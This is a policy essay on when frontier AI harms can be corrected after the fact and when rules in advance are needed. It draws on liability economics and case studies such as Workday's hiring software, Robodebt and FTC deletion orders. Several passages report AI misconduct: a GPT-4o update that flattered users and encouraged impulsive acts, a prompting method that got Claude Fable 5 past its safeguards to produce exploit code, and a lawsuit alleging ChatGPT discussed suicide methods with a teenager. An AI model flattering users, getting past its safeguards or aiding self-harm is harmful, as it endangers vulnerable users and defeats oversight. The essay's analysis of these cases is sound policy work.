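# Which frontier AI harms can be corrected afterwards: reversibility, recallability and the case for rules in advance

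## How harm is corrected after the fact, and what correction needs

Governments control dangerous activities in two main ways. An ex ante rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a product, hold a licence, disclose a hazard or stay out of an activity. Ex post correction stops, repairs, compensates or punishes a harm after it has occurred, for example through a lawsuit, a fine, a refund or a product recall. On the roads, learners must pass a driving test before they drive alone. If one of them later runs a red light and hits a cyclist, a court can order the driver to pay for the bicycle and the hospital bill.

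Lawmakers now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. It classes licensing, testing before release and limits on a system's capabilities as mainly preventive, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as mainly responsive. Lawsuits for damages fit neither category neatly, because companies pay after the harm but the prospect of paying changes what they do beforehand. Liability counts here as ex post correction because the duty to pay arises only once someone has been harmed, though part of the purpose of correction is to influence earlier conduct.

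### The five steps of correction

To correct a harm, someone has to notice it, trace it to a cause, stop the source, repair or compensate for the damage, and deter others from causing similar harm. Suppose a company sells an electric heater with a thermostat that sometimes sticks, and a few of the heaters start fires.

In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2008) argues that lawsuits suit harms that victims observe for themselves, such as a house fire, because the victims already know about the harm and have good reason to report it. Regulation or taxes may do better where the state has to go looking for the harm, as it does with some AI harms. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that when people suspect an online platform of damaging its users' mental health, the platform is often the only party with the behavioural data, such as time spent on the device, that could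 settle the matter.

Tracing requires evidence that connects the fire to the thermostat and the thermostat to its maker. Under a basic principle of liability law, a party pays only for losses that it caused. If cancers appear near a factory that has polluted the area, the factory owes damages only for the cancers its pollution caused. Shavell defends the principle on economic grounds, since a firm that had to pay for every cancer in the district might have to close a plant worth keeping open. Courts have traditionally asked whether the defendant more probably than not caused the loss. When nobody can tell which cancers the pollution caused, a polluter that is less than 50 percent likely to have caused each one pays nothing, however many people it has made ill.

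Someone must then be able to stop the source. The heater company can halt sales in an afternoon, but to recall the units already in people's homes it needs sales records, a way to reach the buyers, and buyers who act on the notice. For images on the internet, platforms hold most of the power to stop the source, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 United States federal law, requires them to remove intimate images published without consent once they receive a notification. Correction must also be fast, because a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a deepfake (a realistic fabricated image or recording) that spreads in the last days of an election campaign can do its damage before any remedy arrives.

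Repair or compensation is possible only if someone can restore what was lost or provide a substitute that counts as adequate redress, and if the payer has enough money. Builders can replace a burnt kitchen, but no one can bring back a person who died in the fire, and it is hard to say whether a payment to the family is adequate redress. Getting the money is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and other administrative costs add up to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the burden falls unevenly, because victims bear the loss first and seek payment later, and those who cannot afford a lawyer, or whose individual losses are too small to justify a suit, may never recover anything.

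If compensation were the only purpose of liability, ordinary insurance would provide it more cheaply. The case for the liability system must therefore rest largely on deterrence. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses a small example to show how deterrence is supposed to work. An accident causes a loss of 100, and the injurer can choose among three levels of care.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
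|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, while high care costs another 3 and reduces them by only 2 more. An injurer who never has to pay for harm will spend nothing on care, and the total cost will be 15. Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. The injurer's costs are then the same as society's, so the injurer chooses moderate care. Under negligence, the more common rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at moderate care, the injurer again chooses moderate care, spending 3 to avoid liability. In general, the best level of care is the spending *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident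 at that level of spending and *h* is the harm.

Deterrence depends on the earlier steps because an injurer responds only to the payments it expects to make. Suppose victims manage to notice, trace and sue in only a fraction *q* of cases. Under strict liability, the injurer expects to pay 15*q* if it takes no care and 3 + 10*q* if it takes moderate care, so it stops taking care once *q* falls below 60 percent. The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, so that an injurer who pays in half the cases pays double. This works only if courts know *q* and the injurer can afford the higher damages. Insurance can further weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is.

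Negligence also has a gap, because a careful driver pays nothing extra for driving twice as far, although every trip adds some risk. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that courts would struggle to include in a standard of care, and he gives research and development as an example. That would cover much of what an AI developer does.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and safety regulation

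In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, Shavell (1983) argues that four factors determine when the law should rely on liability and when it should regulate safety directly.

One is knowledge of the risk. Companies often understand their own products better than officials do, and liability lets the companies choose the precautions. In the example above, an official who mistakenly required high care would raise the total cost from 13 to 14, and one who required no care would raise it to 15. Regulation has the advantage where a public authority knows more than the firms, perhaps because it can study accidents across a whole industry.

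Correction also depends on the injurer's ability to pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than its assets would cover. Such a company cannot pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of damages deters it too little. A duty to install a safety device, by contrast, binds a company whatever its assets.

An injurer may also escape suit because the victims cannot identify it or because suing would cost each of them more than the loss. Shavell describes a harm that is certain to occur unless the injurer takes a precaution costing one hundredth as much as the harm. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to take the precaution.

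Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation. Courts and lawyers start work only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator generally has to spend money supervising companies that would never have hurt anyone.

Knowledge and administrative cost tend to favour liability, while injurers' inability to pay and their chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Shavell judged the law broadly rational on this test, since it leaves ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates significant hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that either tool can be better than the other, and that using both is generally an improvement.

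Irreversibility is not among the four determinants. The basic model treats a permanent injury the same way as a dented car, as an amount of harm *h*, and liability deters both equally well if the injurer expects to pay *h* and is able to. An argument that the law must act in advance because a harm can't be undone therefore needs another premise, for example that no sum of money measures the harm, that no company could pay for it, or that its source goes on causing damage after the court has ruled.

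### The case for waiting

Advocates of permissionless innovation hold that people should be free by default to try new technologies without asking for approval. They prefer to correct harms afterwards because experience reveals failures that nobody predicted. They argue that requirements for prior approval block useful experiments, a loss that nobody sees, and tend to stay in force after the technology has moved on. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, also worries that established technology companies will shape any special AI rules to suit themselves, and he would rather rely on the general law of torts, contract and crime.

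Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, prefers lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law for most AI systems but makes an exception for autonomous weapons, where he accepts strict precaution. In the *Weekend Interview* of the R Street Institute, his own think tank, he reserved precaution for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His earlier essay has almost the same list with "or" in place of "and". Requiring every condition would exclude a permanent catastrophe with a probability of one in fifty, while requiring only one could let irreversibility alone justify a rule in advance, which could make the exception very wide.

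### Frontier models and their weights

The AI systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. As that level rises, a model can leave the category within months without changing. Developers train these models by having computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output improves. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

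Developers distribute models in two ways. A closed model stays on computers the provider controls, and users reach it only through the provider's service, as with ChatGPT. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. The difference affects how harm can be corrected. The provider of a closed model can keep records of how people use it, block a customer, change the model's behaviour or switch the service off. A developer that has published weights can delete its own download page, but it has no comparable control over copies on other people's machines. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that encouraging open-weight models could keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but would also make it harder to restrain malicious users and enforce the law.

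### The proposed sorting

The distinction between harms suggests that the law can wait and correct an AI harm afterwards if people can notice it, trace it, stop its source and repair or pay for the damage, and if the prospect of paying restrains the next developer. Rules should apply in advance where copied weights, spreading knowledge, entrenched power (control that the usual means of removal can no longer undo) or loss of control over an AI system would prevent correction. This claim still has to be tested. Some harms classed as correctable may be permanent for the people who suffer them, and some classed as uncorrectable may be easier to contain, or harder to prevent by law, than the claim assumes.

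## Four separate questions: undoing, recalling, compensating and size

People who call an AI harm irreversible may mean that nobody can repair the damage, that nobody can withdraw the system that caused it, that no payment would make up for it, or just that it is enormous. Anyone who argues for rules in advance has to say which they mean, because each claim needs its own evidence and a harm can fit one description without fitting the others.

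A harm is reversible if someone can restore its victims or the affected institutions to roughly their earlier state at tolerable cost. A source of harm, such as a product, a model or a piece of information, is recallable if someone can still withdraw it from everyone who holds it. A harm is compensable if people accept money or another substitute as adequate redress, whether or not the harm is reversible. Size is the amount of damage, measured in deaths, injuries or money.

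Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot as a closed model, and the chatbot tells a man to double his dose of heart medicine, and he dies. The company can switch the chatbot off that afternoon, so the source of the harm is recallable, but the death is permanent. As with the fatal heater fire, it is hard to say whether money could be adequate compensation.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a small model that sorts holiday photographs. Thousands of people download it within a week, and after that nobody can get every copy back, but no harm results. A rule that applied to every unrecallable model would cover this one too, imposing a burden with no benefit.

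Finally, a faulty update written by an AI coding tool stops card payments across a country for two days. The harm is large, but engineers reinstall the earlier version, banks refund the late fees, and most people are soon back where they started. An outage on that scale causes many separate harms, though, and a diabetic who could not buy insulin may have suffered one that lasts after the payment network is repaired.

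### The damage and its source

Reversibility is whether the damage can be undone, and recallability is whether its source can be stopped. When a company switches off its medical chatbot after a man's death, it protects future patients but does nothing for him. A bank that refunds a fraud victim repairs the damage but leaves the fraudster's software running.

A source that cannot be recalled can go on causing harm after everyone knows it is dangerous. If a source causes harm *h* each month, people take *D* months to recognise the danger, and its owner then takes *R* months to withdraw it, the total harm is *h(D + R)*. If nobody can withdraw it, the harm continues for *T* months after the discovery, until defences improve or people stop using the source, and the total is *h(D + T)*.

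Suppose fraudsters use a language model to steal $10 million a month, and banks notice after three months. If the model is closed and its provider needs one more month to block the fraudsters, the losses come to $40 million. If the fraudsters have a copy of published weights and the banks need two more years to build defences, the losses come to $270 million. Each theft is equally easy to refund in both cases. The extra $230 million comes from thefts that happened after the banks noticed.

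The harm in this sum should be the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If the fraudsters could switch to an equally good program within a day, a recall would prevent very little harm. Recall also works only against harm that has yet to happen. If the first misuse of a model started a pandemic, withdrawing the model a month later would prevent much less harm than the *h(D + R)* formula suggests, because the formula assumes that harm accumulates over time. A closed model can therefore need rules in advance too.

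### Eight AI harms on four scales

The scores below are judgements about a typical case of each harm. "Yes" in the money column means people would generally accept money as redress, though the party at fault may be unable to pay.

| Harm | Can anyone undo the damage? | Can anyone recall the source? | Is money adequate redress? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed hiring tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Small for each employer, large across many |
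| A chatbot falsely accuses a named person of a crime | Disputed | The chatbot, yes; copies of the accusation, often no | Partly | Usually one person |
| A patient dies after following a closed chatbot's advice | No | Yes | Disputed | One death |
| Fraudsters use an open-weight model to steal savings | Mostly | No | Yes | Small for each victim, large in total |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack causes a nationwide outage | Mostly | Only if the attackers used a closed model | Mostly | Large |
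| An open-weight model helps someone start a pandemic | No | No | No | Catastrophic |
| A ruler uses AI surveillance to disable every check on his power | Disputed | Only with the ruler's consent | No | Very large |
| People lose control of an AI system | Disputed | Not while control is lost | Depends on the damage | Disputed, from negligible to catastrophic |

Two papers come close to contradicting each other on how easily the hiring tool's harm can be reversed. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models for bias in realistic uses, puts recruitment in its most severe tier, partly because the effects of unfair rejection are hard to reverse and can last through a career. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) classes algorithmic discrimination against individuals as financial and occupational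 harm, which it ranks as the easiest of eleven categories to reverse.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we treat undoing and compensating as separate questions. Khan and Prithula count insurance and welfare payments among the ways to reverse a financial loss, but these payments compensate for the loss rather than undo it. A court can award the rejected applicant her lost wages and perhaps order the employer to hire her, but it cannot give her the five years of experience she would have gained or the promotions that would have followed. Her harm is therefore largely compensable but only partly reversible, although some people would say that money cannot compensate for discrimination at all.

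Whether the harm from the false accusation can be undone is disputed, because a retraction restores a reputation only among the people who hear it. Recall is also complicated, because the provider can stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, but the claim itself also causes harm and continues to circulate in screenshots and people's memories.

The dispute over the last two rows is about facts that nobody has yet observed at the relevant scale. Dictatorships have fallen through revolts, lost wars and the deaths of rulers, and people disagree about whether AI would prevent them from falling in these ways. An AI system that escapes control might do no harm before engineers regain control, or it might do irreparable damage.

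Compensation can fail for reasons that have little to do with permanence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses Louis W. Pauly's scheme to sort risks by their complexity and by how long an effective response takes. Insurers do best with low-complexity risks, where they can identify the victims and quantify the losses. Some major insurers are testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. A nuclear reactor accident also counts as low in complexity, although its effects unfold over a long period. Private insurance can cover part of the loss, and the state often pays for losses above a ceiling.

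Even a small harm can be hard to compensate. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The case involved one victim and one false statement, but it raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws applied, and the lawsuit did not go ahead. Tran also argues that a catastrophic harm would be more than any single state could remedy. The judgment-proof problem can therefore extend from companies to governments.

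### Cost, time and changes of class

The reversibility column gives only short answers, but harms differ in how long they take to reverse and how much that costs. Engineers can restore a payment network in days. Khan and Prithula classify effects lasting one to ten years as medium-term and those lasting generations as long-term, and they note that a collapsed ecosystem may need centuries to recover, if it recovers at all. A historian would call a harm that takes fifteen years to repair reversible, but it is irreversible for a worker who is fifty-five when it happens. Anyone who calls a harm reversible should therefore say how long the repair takes, what it costs and who goes without in the meantime.

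Size can also affect whether a harm can be corrected. A bank can refund one stolen account, but if thieves empty ten million accounts in a weekend, the bank may fail before it refunds most of them. Khan and Prithula use the term "scalability" for harms that are minor individually but become severe when repeated across a population. The four questions are separate, but their answers are often correlated. For example, a very large harm is more likely to be permanent than a small one of the same kind.

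A harm may move from one class to another. If software companies repair the flaws that an attack tool exploits, published copies of the tool remain unrecallable but do less damage, so *T* in the earlier formula becomes shorter. Harms can become harder to correct much more quickly. A closed model is recallable until someone steals its weights and posts them online. An intimate deepfake is recallable while it is on one person's phone, and perhaps while it is on one website, but after thousands of people have saved it, nobody can retrieve every copy.

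Some harms also appear only after a long delay, a property that Khan and Prithula call manifestation latency. By the time people learn that the damage is permanent, it may be too late to recall the source. A classification made when a model is released is therefore a forecast, and regulators would have to revise it as copies spread and defences develop.

### Reversibility in published taxonomies

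Several published schemes use reversibility to sort harms or set levels of oversight, and most combine it with at least one of the other questions.

Khan and Prithula's taxonomy contains more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories. They argue that irreversibility makes a harm worse because it removes "the possibility of repair or compensation". Irreversibility rules out repair, more or less by definition, but it doesn't rule out compensation. Courts have long awarded damages for permanent injuries, and a person who loses a hand may reasonably accept a payment that covers a prosthesis and retraining. Whether that compensation is adequate is a separate question, which the quoted claim doesn't address.

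The ranking also mixes damage to things with damage to people. It puts harm to physical infrastructure second for irreversibility, above bodily harm in third place, partly because a dam failure or a bridge collapse can kill. If those deaths are counted as bodily harm instead, there is little reason to rank infrastructure higher, because a country can rebuild a dam, though at great expense. Several notes in the ranking table also sit beside the wrong category, so the order is better read as a rough guide than as a finding.

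According to Khan and Prithula, how much reversibility matters depends on the moral theory. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, give it great weight because permanent harm goes on reducing welfare. Theories based on duties or rights give it much less, because breaking a duty or violating a right is wrong even if someone later repairs the damage. On those views, even if an employer can remedy a discriminatory rejection afterwards, that does not justify a law that permits the discrimination.

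Other schemes merge reversibility with size. HALF sorts nine uses of language models into severe, moderate and mild tiers, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Mekky and colleagues assign the tiers based on irreversibility, the vulnerability of the people affected and how quickly bias turns into harm. The tier alone does not show which of these factors put a use there. Medical advice and recruitment both count as severe, although medical advice can kill a patient within hours and recruitment mostly does its damage over years. Mekky and colleagues accept that the setting matters, and would move translation from moderate to severe if a hospital used it for patient instructions.

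The weights also make less difference than Mekky and colleagues report. They say that GPT-4.1, one of the eight models they tested, scores 60.3 out of 100 without weights and 47.5 with them. But each model's unweighted figure matches its score on just one of the twelve datasets, a test of stereotypes in question answering. A plain average of GPT-4.1's twelve published scores is about 48.6, so the weights lower it by roughly one point. The same calculation for the other models shows that the weights change no model's average by more than about three points.

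The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs software that federal departments use in decisions about people, combines size, reversibility and duration in a single scale with four levels. Decisions at the lowest level have little or no impact and their effects are usually reversible and brief, while those at the highest have very high impact and their effects are usually irreversible and perpetual. The revised wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) keeps all three properties in every level. A single scale has no obvious place for a system that delays a million benefit payments by a week, or for one that wrongly and permanently affects a handful of people.

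Officials work out a system's level with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions and a maximum of 169 points. The impacts it covers include reversibility and duration, as well as effects on rights, health and economic interests. But the level depends on the total, so a system whose decisions nobody can undo may get a low level if it scores few points elsewhere.

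The "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" in Duseja's *Beyond Remediation* comes closest to keeping the questions apart. It is a proposed threshold for adding safeguards in advance, and it treats a harm as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost to "functional equivalence" within a period relevant to governance. It separates reversibility from size by assigning ordinary remedies to restorable harms from a product, strict liability to localised irreversible harms, and precautionary design requirements to systemic irreversible harms. It leaves job losses from automation to economic policy, because in that case the product is working as intended.

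A harm must also alter trust or standing across many decisions and spread through networks faster than a central authority can contain it to cross the baseline. The trust condition suits misinformation and defamation, two of Duseja's main cases. It fits a pandemic poorly, because mass death would warrant precaution even if no institution's reputation suffered.

The baseline handles compensation and recall less well. Strict liability for a localised permanent harm makes the injurer pay, which may deter future harms, but it leaves open whether money adequately compensates the person already harmed. The condition about spread concerns the spread of harm, but a model's weights can spread for years before they cause any. The design requirements in *Beyond Remediation* include traceable human oversight and records of where content came from. A developer can build both into a closed service, but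 anyone who holds a copy of published weights can run the model without them.

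## Faulty products and discriminatory decisions

The medical chatbot and the hiring tool in the table of eight harms both run on computers that their providers control, so if ordinary correction works for any AI harm, it should work for the harms they cause. Companies have withdrawn closed models within days. But people who believe software cost them jobs, and people whom a government wrongly pursued for debts, have waited years for redress.

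### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations about going hungry when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

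A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI improves its models by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights towards answers that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's early view was that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

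People noticed the fault quickly because anyone who used ChatGPT could see it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints, although OpenAI had not announced the update. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday. In the earlier formula, *D* was about three days and *R* about two.

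OpenAI still had the old version, so it could roll back the update by sending users' requests to the old weights. Unlike a heater company recalling a product, it did not have to find its customers or persuade them to return anything. But the rollback did not help anyone who had already left a job or stopped taking a medicine with ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI describes no attempt to find or compensate such people, and families have since sued over deaths they link to chatbots.

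The episode gives some support to those who would rather learn from experience than require approval. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Legally required tests would also have missed the fault unless someone had thought to check for sycophancy. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. It later voluntarily promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. It paid no damages that might deter another company.

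### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every user that Friday. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from supplying either model to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* says the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

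In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern and complains that it did not explain the security concern in any detail. The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

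Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, Fable 5 added almost no risk, and the suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says government testers also judged its safeguards very strong.

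To get the model back into service, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access on 1 July.

The case is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. It doesn't show whether harm can be repaired, since Anthropic's account mentions no attack that used the technique. The government acted after release but before any known harm, so its order was closer to a rule made in advance than to a correction afterwards. If regulators discover a danger only after launch, being able to recall the model gives them a second chance to prevent harm. They can also order a recall without good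 reason, and Anthropic's customers lost a product for more than two weeks over what may have been a minor flaw.

### Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's personnel software, and that all of them rejected him. Some of the rejections came within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2021 he filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

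This kind of harm is much harder to notice than a flattering chatbot because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, cites experts who think few such lawsuits have been filed because many applicants do not know that employers use AI. Even an applicant who knows cannot tell from one rejection whether the software treats older people worse. Mobley's age claim relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, even if no one intended it. Proving this requires statistics on many applicants, and the companies hold the data.

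Much of the case has been about tracing the harm to Workday. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. She reasoned that they all raised the same question of whether the system disadvantaged older applicants. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, and that its contracts stopped it from looking at applicants' confidential data. Lin noted that the contracts made an exception for court orders.

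The applicants also had to establish which employers had turned on the AI features. They proposed to identify the companies they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would be unfair to the customers, and HR Dive reports that the judge instead let Workday give an outside administrator a list of employers that used the AI features. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

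On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained did not include it.

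Workday also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, because people who join a lawsuit over repeated rejections will report rejections from both groups of employers. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off, but that is impossible without the applicants' ages.

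Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027, almost six years after Mobley's first complaint. The hearing will decide only whether the applicants can sue together. Infobae reports that if Workday wins, it wants the court to dismiss the claims of those who joined and leave them free to sue individually. The applicants told the court in September that the cost and complexity of the case made individual suits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Shavell describes the same problem, in which a claim costs more to bring than it is worth.

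Stopping the source of the alleged discrimination would be comparatively simple, since employers can already turn the features off. The applicants want a court order to end it, and under Lin's reasoning they can seek one without showing that they would have got the jobs. Damages are harder to resolve, because an applicant's qualifications could affect the right to claim them. The court might therefore have to decide once whether Workday is liable and then assess each applicant's losses separately.

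Federal enforcement has also weakened during the case. The EEOC supported Mobley early on, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the guidance the agency cited was later deleted and that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact. Private lawsuits can continue without the agencies. Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on a disparate impact theory, and in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

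### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a trained model, but it shows how correction works when an automated system makes the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. From 2015 the government compared welfare records with the annual income reported to the tax office, and often assumed that people had earned this income evenly through the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months while unemployed. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits, so she receives a demand for money she does not owe.

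These victims knew something had happened to them because they received the demands. The error was also easy to trace because one government had applied one method and kept records of the debts. Even so, the scheme ran for about four years before it was declared unlawful in 2019. According to the Federal Court's judgment of June 2021, the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

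The government agreed to refund what it had collected. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the 2021 settlement added A$112 million for interest and legal costs, and a promise not to pursue the invalid debts. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, later uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account, SBS reports. The victims' lawyers appealed in 2024, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each.

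The last large payment was approved seven years after the scheme was found unlawful and eleven years after it began. Anyone who missed the 6 March 2026 registration deadline lost the right to a share, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives. A refund with interest restores the money but cannot reverse those harms.

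The Netherlands paid far more per victim. Its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after a risk-scoring model had selected them for checks. In answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total at over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. About 60 percent of recognised victims received exactly €30,000, the fixed minimum. A fixed sum spares parents from proving every loss, but it will overpay some and underpay others unless officials assess further damage separately. Some families are still waiting for that assessment, according to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal).

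Robodebt's harm was also avoidable. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. As with GPT-4o, the doubt was raised in time, but nobody was obliged to resolve it before going ahead.

### Orders to delete models and data

A company that pays refunds or damages still keeps whatever it built with the data of the people it wronged. If it trained a model on photographs it had no right to use, deleting the photographs does not undo their effect on the model's weights. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore ordered several companies to delete models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

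Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, agreed to such an order in January 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept photographs from closed accounts after promising to delete them. It had also used faces from users' photographs to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts, numerical descriptions of the faces of people who had not consented, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photographs. The company had to confirm the deletions in a sworn statement but paid no fine.

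Deletion removes the source of the harm and may deter other companies, because a developer could lose a product that cost far more to build than any likely fine, but it does not compensate the people harmed. It also works only if the developer holds every copy, since an order against a company does not bind strangers who have copied its files. When the FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over its use of facial recognition in shops, it required the company to delete images and the algorithms derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Telling third parties can work if a company has contracts with a few suppliers and knows how to contact them.

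Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, its developer can delete its own copy and truthfully swear that it has, while other people keep using theirs. This is one reason attempts to withdraw published weights have failed.

### Why some corrections took days and others years

OpenAI and Anthropic could act quickly because they controlled their models and had older ones to offer in the meantime. They could protect future users without first working out who had been harmed or how badly. But recallability does not explain why these cases differ from those of Workday and the Australian government. Workday's customers can switch off its features just as easily, and the government could have stopped sending demands at any time.

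In the slow cases, correction depended on evidence and on whether the party in control was willing to act. Robodebt's victims had records of their debts, and the government could afford to pay, so a court could eventually order large sums. Workday's applicants still lack some of the data they need to show that any harm occurred. If employers had to tell applicants when software scores them, and to keep records that allow outcomes to be compared by age, a future applicant in Mobley's position could find out much sooner whether he had a case. Those would be rules set in advance, even though the harm they address is correctable under the proposed sorting. The law can therefore wait for such harms to occur only if other rules have already secured the evidence needed to correct them.

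## Permanent harm to individuals

Refunds could not help the Robodebt victims who took their own lives. An AI harm can be permanent for one person and still fall far below the thresholds governments use for catastrophes, which usually start at dozens of deaths. If irreversibility alone justified rules in advance, it would justify them for these harms too.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note. They say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

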